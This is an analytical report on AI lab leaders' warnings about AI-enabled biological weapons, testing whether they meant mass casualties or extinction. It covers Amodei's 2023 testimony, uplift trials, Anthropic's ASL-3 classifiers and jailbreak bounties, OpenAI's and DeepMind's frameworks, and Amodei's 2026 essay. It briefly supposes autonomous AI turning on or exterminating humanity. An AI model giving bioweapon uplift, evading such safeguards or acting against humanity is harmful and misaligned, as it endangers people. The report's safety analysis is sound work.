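# What AI lab leaders have said about AI-enabled biological weapons, and whether they mean mass death or extinction

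## The terms, the early remarks and Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023

Biological weapons are germs or toxins used to sicken or kill people. Since 2023 the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned that their own products could make such weapons easier to build. Those products are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then answer questions, write and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs a good deal of specialist knowledge, and the worry is that a model trained on that knowledge might supply it to anyone who asks. Researchers call the size of this help "uplift", meaning how much more likely someone is to succeed at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet.

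Most of the statements come from three chief executives. Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher, co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Some of their colleagues and rivals have also commented: Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Mustafa Suleyman, who headed the start-up Inflection AI in 2023 and was chief executive of Microsoft AI by June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. This report uses "lab leader" to mean the chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists of the companies that build the most capable models. Documents that a company publishes in its own name are a different kind of evidence from its leader's own statements.

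### Four scales of harm

Lab leaders have talked about harm on very different scales. Mass casualties means thousands to many millions of deaths, in an event that humanity survives. Extinction means the death of every human being. Existential risk includes extinction and also a collapse from which humanity could never recover. Catastrophic risk is the companies' own term and the least precise of the four, because each company's safety policy sets its own scale for it, usually far below extinction.

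An engineered disease that killed ten million people would be a horror, but it would kill roughly 0.12% of the world's population of about 8.2 billion and leave about 8.19 billion people alive. A disease a hundred times worse would kill a billion people, or about 12%. Evidence that AI makes a deadly attack more likely is therefore not by itself evidence about extinction. To conclude that AI makes extinction more likely, someone would also have to argue either that a pathogen could reach and kill everybody or that the survivors could never rebuild.

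### Engineered pathogens and AI before July 2023

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post written before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought other threats were "more certain to happen", such as an engineered virus that incubates for a long time and kills a large share of the people it infects, but "unlikely to destroy every human in the universe" in the way a superhuman machine could. He pictured a machine that pursues some goal, needs resources people are using, and wipes people out without any ill will. He did not explain why a virus would leave survivors, and he gave no numbers for either danger.

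Legg had put the two much closer together four years earlier. In 2011 an interviewer who was e-mailing experts about the risks of AI asked him how AI compared with other existential risks, which the interviewer glossed as events of the human-extinction type. Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century and an engineered pathogen as "a close second", adding that he knew little about the latter. Taken at face value, this means he considered an engineered pathogen an extinction risk, which Altman declined to call it. But it is thin evidence of a considered view, because Legg is a computer scientist, he wrote only a few words, and the question was already about extinction. He was just as imprecise about AI. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

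Both men were ranking separate dangers, and neither suggested that an AI would help someone make the pathogen. By the spring of 2023 Altman had connected AI and pathogens. On 16 May he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that new rules should apply to models above certain thresholds of ability. The Washington Times (2023) reported that when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman first named a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and then one "that could help create novel biological agents". Talking to reporters the same day, in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*, he gave an AI that designs new pathogens and one that hacks into computers as examples of "scary AI". He did not mention a death toll in either remark.

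Two weeks later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published the document that people quote most often when they say that lab leaders fear extinction. Signatories of the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hassabis, Altman, Amodei, Legg, Suleyman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.

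That sentence mentions pandemics as a comparison. The signatories asked governments to treat AI as seriously as they should treat pandemics; they did not assert that AI would cause a pandemic or that a pandemic could end humanity. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) supports this reading. It ties the extinction risk to "advanced, future AI systems", and the group's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use among the immediate risks, separate from the threat to human existence. He cited COVID-19 as a lesson in preparing early. The sentence leaves open how AI might kill everyone, so some signatories may well have had an AI-assisted plague in mind, but signing it did not commit them to that view.

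Fortune (2023) turned the request for equal priority into a claim about equal danger when it reported a warning that AI threatens humanity's survival "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". The Center had invited this reading with its own headline, which described the extinction risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

In July, Anthropic's Clark told the United Nations Security Council that an AI system which improves our understanding of biology can also help build biological weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a UN summary of the meeting. A week later, Amodei made the same case to the Senate at much greater length.

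### The testimony of 25 July 2023

Amodei testified before the same subcommittee as Altman had, alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. His written and spoken testimony differ in important ways.

Both rest on a six-month study in which Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts to find out whether its models could help someone misuse biology. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post Anthropic published the day after the hearing, outlines the study. (Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to get bad behaviour out of a system before someone else does.) The team began by working out what kind of information would be dangerous, how a person would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers would need to be to matter. One harmful-sounding answer matters little, since a would-be attacker has to combine many correct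 ones. The experts then spent more than 150 hours probing the model through a secure interface, without the monitoring that covers the public version, and the company built quantitative tests of the model's abilities.

They found that models of the time could sometimes give accurate and detailed answers at an expert's level. Such answers were rare in most areas but not in all, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone, and could enable them to do some tasks they otherwise could not. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". The company also reported that changes in training and automatic filters reduced the harmful answers, and that it had already built these into its public model.

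Outsiders could check almost none of this. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, promised the senators the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings to any who wanted more. The public accounts do not specify which steps the models filled in, how often they got them right, or how much better the larger models did. There is a decent reason to withhold these details, because a list of what a model gets right would help someone trying to make a biological weapon, but everyone else is left to take the company's word. Amodei added that the officials and researchers Anthropic had briefed all found the results "disquieting". This is some evidence that informed people took the results seriously, though it also relies on his account.

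There was another gap that secrecy does not explain. Anthropic still wanted to measure how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine, which is what "uplift" means. "Likely small today" therefore looks like the judgement of experts who had spent a long time with the model, rather than a measured difference between people with and without a model. Anthropic later ran small controlled studies of that kind, in which a model gave novices some uplift but even the best plan still contained critical mistakes.

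Amodei wrote that certain steps in using biology to do harm require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks and a high level of specialised expertise. He said models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggested "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces, giving many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

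The extrapolation relies on growth rates he gave earlier in the text. He wrote that one can roughly measure a model's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, that their speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates imply growth of between about sixfold and twentyfold a year, which comes to a factor of 32 over two years at the slow end and 8,000 over three years at the fast end. These figures measure what goes into a model, but the public testimony has no data on how much extra computing it takes to turn "some steps, unreliably" into "all the missing pieces".

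It is also a forecast about ability, and Amodei predicted neither an attack nor a number of deaths. In his spoken statement he called the scarcity of expertise "one of the things that currently keeps us safe", which implies that there are others, but he did not discuss what they are or how long they would last.

In his written testimony, Amodei said models may come to fill in every missing piece "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left that clause out when he read his opening statement aloud. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the sentence goes straight from the missing pieces to "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He was shortening a longer text to fit his time, and he mentioned the safeguards in Anthropic's own models a few sentences later, so the omission probably doesn't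 reflect a change of mind. When questioned by the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, he said the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", without stating a condition. But near the end of the hearing he restated the condition more loosely, warning that "If we don't have things in place" to restrain what people can do with AI, "we're going to have a really bad time".

Without the clause, Amodei would be wrong if no public model gave serious help with a weapon by the deadline. With the clause included, that outcome could also mean that the guardrails worked. A fairer test of the written version is what a model can do with its safeguards off, which is close to how Anthropic's experts had worked.

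Amodei's deadline of two to three years from the hearing falls between July 2025 and July 2026. He gave a wider range when Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses for their main recommendations, saying that to focus minds on the biological risks he would target "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". The narrower window is the better one to judge him by, since it appears in both his written testimony and his opening statement.

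### Where Amodei placed biology

The testimony appears unusually clear about scale. Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, present or imminent, included bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when models had become much better at science and engineering and people could misuse them "to cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks came from increasingly autonomous systems and extended to the possibility that a sufficiently powerful AI might threaten "humanity as a whole". He used the term "existential risk" only for that last possibility.

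Amodei also placed the extinction statement of May 2023 under long-term risks. He told the senators that he had signed it and regarded those risks as "at least potentially real", but too abstract and distant to make good policy about directly. He suggested approaching them through more imminent dangers "that serve as practice for them". On this account, dealing with the threat of a biological attack is practice for dealing with existential risk, which is a separate problem.

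Amodei's medium-term and long-term categories can overlap. He wrote that the long-term risks also include people misusing highly autonomous systems, and he did not rule out biology as the means. He also did not define "large-scale", which could mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of millions. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he called the medium-term danger "a grave threat to U.S. national security", a phrase that implies mass casualties but falls well short of the end of humanity.

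Blumenthal told the witnesses that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and that it made him think of a machine that could, "on its own, develop a pandemic virus". His example combined two risks, a person misusing a model and a model acting autonomously. Amodei separated them in his reply. He placed the biological risks in two to three years and expected "the risks from truly autonomous models" later, though perhaps not much later.

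His requests to Congress followed the same order of urgency. He wanted the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on company servers, which thieves might copy. He wanted new and more powerful models to pass mandatory tests, both during development and before release, with the misuse of biology among the national security risks that should have "top priority". He conceded in writing that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He also asked for money for the science of testing, chiefly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. He had no preference between a new regulator and the existing ones. In the discussion he also warned about models that companies release for anyone to download, because a company can then no longer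 watch how people use its model or cut them off.

### How the hearing reached the public

Within a day, much of this precision was missing from a Reuters report, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (Bartz, 2023). It quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools "can fill in some of these steps" but omitted "albeit incompletely and unreliably". It did report that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon and that Amodei called the risk medium-term, but it left out his timeframe of two to three years. It also joined the end of his forecast to the start of his next sentence, so a claim about systems of 2025 or 2026 reads like a claim about AI in general.

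The same Reuters report quotes Blumenthal as saying that the experts who build these systems "are warning of human extinction". In the official record, he speaks of dangers and "potentially even human extinction", in a passage about all three witnesses and many other experts. Perhaps Reuters worked from a prepared text. Its extinction quote appeared a few sentences below the passage on biological weapons, and an editor could easily conflate the two. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reran the Reuters copy under a headline about a bioweapons risk "that could cause human extinction". It also misidentified Amodei as a senator. The law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023) made a subtler error. It cites biological weapons as the specific example of "longer-term risks to humanity", a category Amodei had kept them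 out of.

Other outlets reported the testimony more accurately. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) kept the three time frames apart and put biological weapons in the middle one. The Washington Times (2023), reporting on the day of the hearing, separated a long-term existential risk from the earlier spread of weapons knowledge and kept the words "incompletely and unreliably". But it opened by saying that AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons, whereas Amodei had spoken of a substantial risk. The condition about guardrails was the least well reported part of the testimony. The Press Herald came closest by quoting his remark about having "things in place", but it also reported an unconditional prediction that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years.

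Unlike most of the coverage, the Press Herald also included sceptical views. Sceptics had pointed out that talking up the power of AI can help companies sell it, and Amodei, unlike the other two witnesses, ran a company that had a model on the market and about $300 million from Google. This bears on his motives and does not affect the study's findings, but those findings were not public, so his motives were one of the few things outsiders could assess.

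## From forecast to safeguards, late 2023 to the end of 2025

In July 2023 Amodei could tell the Senate what experts thought of a model after long use, but he had no measurement of how much it helped people who already had the internet. Six months later, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported such a measurement for GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use both GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. The experts given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. All participants wrote answers to five research questions, one for each stage of an attack from the first idea to the release. Specialists from the consultancy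 Gryphon Scientific graded the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". With about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only a very large uplift and could not rule out a smaller one. It also involved no laboratory work, and OpenAI stressed that information alone is not enough to make a biological weapon. OpenAI added that participants had found sensitive material online more easily than it expected. This is slightly at odds with Amodei's point that some of the necessary knowledge is not on Google, although he had claimed that only for certain steps.

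### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

By the spring of 2025 Anthropic was less sure about its newest model. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. The levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment it made in 2023 not to release models capable of catastrophic harm without matching safeguards.

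According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model needs ASL-3 protections once it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A basic background means something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The threshold doesn't specify a number of deaths. But in the model's system card, a technical report on its testing, Anthropic wrote that it concentrates on the biological risks with the largest consequences, "such as pandemics".

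Anthropic did not conclude that Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. Most of its tests can rule out the dangerous ability if a model scores poorly enough, but they cannot confirm it, and the company applies the safeguards if it cannot rule the ability out. Anthropic called activating ASL-3 precautionary because it was still working out whether the protections were necessary, and it said it might return to the previous level. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to give its next most advanced model the stricter protections even if it had not yet determined that they were needed, partly to get practice with them. The activation of ASL-3 is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it looks, and the test results are a better guide.

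The test closest to Amodei's worry was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model than Opus 4) 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 63%. Anthropic measures uplift by dividing each Claude group's score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

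Anthropic's threat analysis had set the acceptable ratio at 2.8 or less, and the ratio that would create significant additional risk at 5 or more. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out ASL-3. That seems reasonable, because the groups were tiny and the company reported the scores for Opus 4 and the control group as plus or minus 13 points. No model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial, because with a control group average of 25%, even perfect plans give a ratio of only 4.

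Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as a sign that a model has reached the threshold, and 0.72 on another. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7 and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. No model could design DNA that was both usable and able to get past synthesis screening, the checks companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. After testing Opus 4 for three days, Deloitte's biosecurity staff thought it substantially raised the risk at some stages, but it also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

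ASL-3 guards against misuse and theft of the model. Additional AI systems called classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear, and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. They mainly target the long series of exchanges that a real weapons project would need, rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also searches past traffic for abuse, exempts vetted organisations with a legitimate need, and pays outsiders who report a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that reliably gets around the protections. The security measures should keep criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model, which a thief could run without any classifier.

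Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, explained the decision to TIME in May 2025. He said someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. This goes further than the trial, in which every plan failed somewhere. Anthropic's modeling may explain the difference. In the system card, the company admitted that it was not sure how its test results translate into the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It does not publish the details of the threats it considers, so outsiders cannot check how it got from flawed plans to a possible pandemic. Kaplan was more careful later in the interview, saying Anthropic did not claim to know that the model was dangerous,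 only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

Kaplan told Perrigo that most other things a terrorist could do might kill ten people or a hundred, whereas "We just saw COVID kill millions of people." He said Anthropic was trying to block only the biological weapons that could cause something like a pandemic, not every one that might kill people. He feared mass casualties, and nothing he told TIME concerned extinction.

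Anthropic gave a more measured account in September. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), it called such scenarios "low-probability/high-impact" and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. It also described a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out basic biological procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave them no visible advantage, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts think, but conceded that a pilot with eight people and easy procedures can't show much more than that.

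### OpenAI's "High" capability

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the rules it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. The first footnote of the revised version defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a minimum, so the definition covers an event that killed everybody, but it also covers an attack that killed 8,000 people, about one in every million alive.

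Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices with basic relevant training enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the next level, Critical, if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering process without human involvement. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The gravest biological scenario in the framework is mass casualties at the Critical level, where OpenAI warns of "millions of deaths."

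When OpenAI published these rules, it wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology, even without safeguards. Two months later, on 18 June, it forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that upcoming models would reach the High level. It added that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one.

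Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He did not think AI was creating completely unknown biological threats yet. "We are more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with," he said. Humanity has survived every disease it knows, so a copy of one could kill a great many people but would be unlikely to kill everyone. An argument that AI-enabled biological weapons could cause extinction would probably have to rest on a previously unknown threat.

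On 17 July 2025, a month after the forecast, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and work through tasks with many steps, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The company treated it as High anyway because earlier models had already been close to that threshold, and a series of improvements that each look minor can push a model past it without any single test showing when that happened.

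The test results are consistent with this uncertainty. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help users a great deal, particularly graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, and might reduce days of research to minutes, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. The model also got details wrong in ways that could set back a semi-experienced person by months. It did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median human expert on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. A separate group of experts tried to use the model to design new biological threats and found no significant uplift over existing resources, so OpenAI had no reason to raise its classification to Critical.

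Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the decision on the same grounds Kaplan had given for Anthropic's. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that nobody could be sure the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but that it would have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations". In August OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its new GPT-5 family, as High, and repeated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice in this way.

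Altman had given no death toll when he mentioned AI-designed pathogens in 2023. In September 2025, he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that people could misuse AI to engineer a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, according to a paraphrase by Storyboard18. Such a pandemic would kill millions but would not cause extinction, which fits his 2015 view that an engineered virus was unlikely to kill everyone. Carlson also asked who decides what ChatGPT will refuse. In a transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Altman says he likes to treat adult users as adults, but that helping people build bioweapons is not in society's interest, even when the person asking is a biologist who means no harm. He offered this as an obvious case, and Carlson agreed.

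### Google DeepMind and Hassabis

Google DeepMind's counterpart to these policies is its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. As of mid-2025, the first level for CBRN weapons was defined as a model being able to significantly help an attacker with few resources, resulting in "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". The framework also sets an alert threshold below each level to give early warning.

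Google DeepMind announced on 1 August 2025, in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold. The model had enough knowledge to help at some stages of an attack in certain scenarios. The company could not yet tell whether it had reached the critical level itself, and added safeguards as a precaution. In little more than ten weeks, all three companies had each put extra safeguards on a model that they could not show to be safe without them.

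Google DeepMind later wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level, and that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not even reached the alert threshold. Between the two reports, however, it had changed the definition of the critical level, which now required "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company said it was looking more directly at real-world harm and less at ability in isolation. That may well be a better test, but a model with more knowledge than its predecessor can still score lower on it. Outside testers gave the new assessment some support, finding that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained people but was of minimal and sometimes negative value to less trained people.

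All this is the company's language, and Hassabis himself said much less about biology. From 2023 to 2025 he usually warned about bad actors in general. In February 2025 he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. In December he named attacks on energy or water systems as the most obvious danger. Some readers may associate him with a starker warning from that April, because his photograph illustrated Nolan's report, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025). The paper it covered, written by researchers at his company, raised the possibility of human-level AI, known as artificial general intelligence or AGI, permanently destroying humanity.

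### How the 2023 forecast held up

Amodei had warned of a "substantial risk" that by some point between July 2025 and July 2026 models would fill in all the missing pieces of a biological attack. Less than half of that period had passed by the end of 2025, so any judgment of the forecast at that date is provisional.

He was right that models would soon know far more. By May 2025, even Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the 22% that human experts average on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems. Beginners could also use that knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks they could do at a computer. Across all tasks, models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On the virology test, novices with models averaged 28%, above the experts'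 22%, while those without averaged 5%. These effects are much larger than those OpenAI had found with GPT-4 two years earlier.

The central claim, that models would supply all the missing pieces, did not come true in any test the companies published in 2025. Even with the safeguards off, every plan in Anthropic's trial had critical failures. The companies reported that they could not rule the danger out, or that they had no definitive evidence of it. Amodei's supporters can fairly point out that he had forecast a risk, and that three competing companies began taking it seriously around the time he had named. But failing to rule out a danger can reflect the limits of a test as much as the abilities of a model, and a forecast of a substantial risk is hard to prove wrong.

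The forecast looks weakest on laboratory work. Until 2025 the few hands-on studies had involved about ten people or fewer, or very short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. Those with models were not significantly more likely to complete all five than those with only the internet. This suggests that a novice's gains on paper shrink considerably in a real laboratory. It doesn't show that models are useless there, and it provides little evidence about people with more training, whom OpenAI's experts had expected to benefit most.

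No one tested whether a person with a model could make a dangerous pathogen and start an epidemic with it, so the death toll of such an attack was a matter of judgement. Google DeepMind tried to estimate the harm from particular scenarios, but called its estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little data to base them on. None of these trials set out to measure whether a pathogen could reach and kill everybody.

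## What Amodei's essays of 2026 say about mass death and extinction

In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that models might soon supply the missing pieces of a biological attack, but he did not say who would carry one out or how many people it would kill. He addressed both questions in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) called the essay a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings.

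The essay is about what Amodei calls "powerful AI", systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. He thought such systems could be one to two years away, or considerably further. The dangers he listed included AI turning on people, economic disruption, and governments or companies using AI to seize power. He discussed biological weapons separately, as part of the danger that individuals and small groups would use AI to cause destruction. To isolate that danger, he assumed that AI does what its users ask and considered what would happen if anyone could rent AI this capable.

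### Motive and ability

Amodei argued that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. He borrowed the idea from the technologist Bill Joy, who had warned 25 years earlier that new technologies would empower "extreme individuals". A disturbed loner can shoot people at a school but probably can't release a plague. Someone who can release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Amodei suspected that people who are more able to kill on that scale may even be less likely to want to.

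Amodei acknowledged exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributed to a lack of ability. Aum Shinrikyo had a member with training in virology, and it tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola.

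He thought AI would break the link by giving the loner the virologist's skill without the virologist's reasons for restraint. He pictured a model that goes beyond reciting facts and guides an average person through a complex process over weeks or months, helping when something goes wrong much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is awkward for this argument. Amodei replied in a footnote that if an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, whether or not most people who would like to try are. That is sound, but it also means that past attacks can't confirm the negative correlation he claims. His better evidence is school shootings, which take little skill and which unskilled people do commit.

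The argument can hold without the correlation, because it depends mainly on a large number of people gaining the ability. Amodei wrote that "added up across millions of people and a few years of time" there was a serious risk of a major attack. He gave no figures. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people could carry out an attack with a model's help, and each has a one in a hundred million chance of doing so each year. The chance of at least one attack in five years is then about 39%. If each person's chance is one in ten billion, it falls to about 0.5%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on this probability, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

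### What he claimed about the models of the time

Amodei wrote that models were approaching the knowledge needed to create and release a biological weapon from start to finish, or "may already have reached" it. He added that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed that models might already be giving substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He thought that models without safeguards were probably nearing the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process.

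The phrase about doubling or tripling resembles the 2.53-fold uplift from the planning trial behind the ASL-3 decision. If that is its source, Amodei overstated the result, because scoring 2.53 times as high does not make a plan 2.53 times as likely to work, especially when it still contains critical failures. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models came closer to measuring success, and it found no significant gain for novices. Anthropic may have unpublished measurements that fit his wording better.

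### Millions of deaths, and mirror life

Writing about terrorists and loners, Amodei feared that if enough malicious people had "an easy way to kill millions of people", one of them would eventually use it. He warned of a major attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". "Or more" sets no upper limit, but he did not describe how such an attack could kill everyone.

He did describe such a route in a passage on mirror life. Many molecules, including the building blocks of proteins and DNA, can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same set of forms, and the enzymes that break down biological material are shaped to fit that set. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Amodei wrote that nothing on Earth might be able to digest it, so it could multiply without control, crowd out other organisms and "in the worst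 case" destroy all life on the planet.

He attached many conditions to this. The danger comes from complete organisms that can reproduce, which would be very difficult to make. Scientists are deeply uncertain about whether anyone can create them and what they would do. According to a 2024 report he cited, scientists might plausibly make mirror bacteria in ten years to a few decades, which he called a wide range. An AI "far more capable than any we have today" might discover how to make them much sooner and help someone do so.

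Mirror life therefore has little in common with the rest of his case. A lone attacker using an AI model would need help with work that trained virologists can already do, but creating a mirror organism would require research that nobody has completed. Mirror life also fits poorly with the argument about motive, because a person would have to want to end all life, including their own, or be reckless enough to risk it. Amodei did not discuss who that might be. He argued that such risks may be obscure and seem unlikely, but that their consequences are too large to ignore. This gives a reason to study mirror life without indicating how likely the disaster is.

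Two other passages are easy to quote out of context. Amodei wrote about AI "exterminating humanity" when discussing systems that act on their own. He also called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", but he was comparing only the ways individuals and small groups could cause destruction. Shortly afterwards, he wrote that people should worry, "likely substantially more so", about larger actors using AI to seize power.

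### The objections and his replies

Amodei thought most sceptics failed to appreciate how fast the technology was improving. This is a fair answer to sceptics who say models will never be dangerous, but a weaker one to those who only deny that they are dangerous now. He also answered four objections individually.

Amodei recalled that sceptics in 2023 said all the necessary information was already on Google. He replied that this was never true, because Google lacks certain key steps and much practical know-how. He added that by the end of 2023 models were "clearly" going beyond Google for some steps. The public evidence from that period doesn't justify "clearly". OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 found a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and Anthropic kept the details of its own study private. His claim is much better supported for the later models that sharply raised novices' scores on biology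 questions.

According to Amodei, sceptics then argued instead that models could supply theory but could not help anyone from end to end. In response, he cited the mid-2025 measurements and Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 and several later models under ASL-3. The published trials support him on planning. His view that models were close to being useful for the whole process is a judgement, and Anthropic's decision adds no independent evidence for it because the company had adopted ASL-3 as a precaution.

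Amodei answered the objection that society could block biological weapons in other ways, above all by screening orders for synthetic DNA. He supported a legal requirement for screening but pointed out that the United States had no federal one. He cited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. This is his best-documented reply, but it shows only that screening was poor, not that good screening would be insufficient. He relied on his own judgement when he called screening a complement to safeguards on models and "not a substitute".

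Amodei thought the best objection was that few people would want to carry out a biological attack. An attacker might well catch the disease, would have little control over who else caught it, and would need months of patience, which most disturbed people lack. Biological attacks also don't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. Amodei added that killers tend to copy one another, so serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, without any change in technology to explain the shift.

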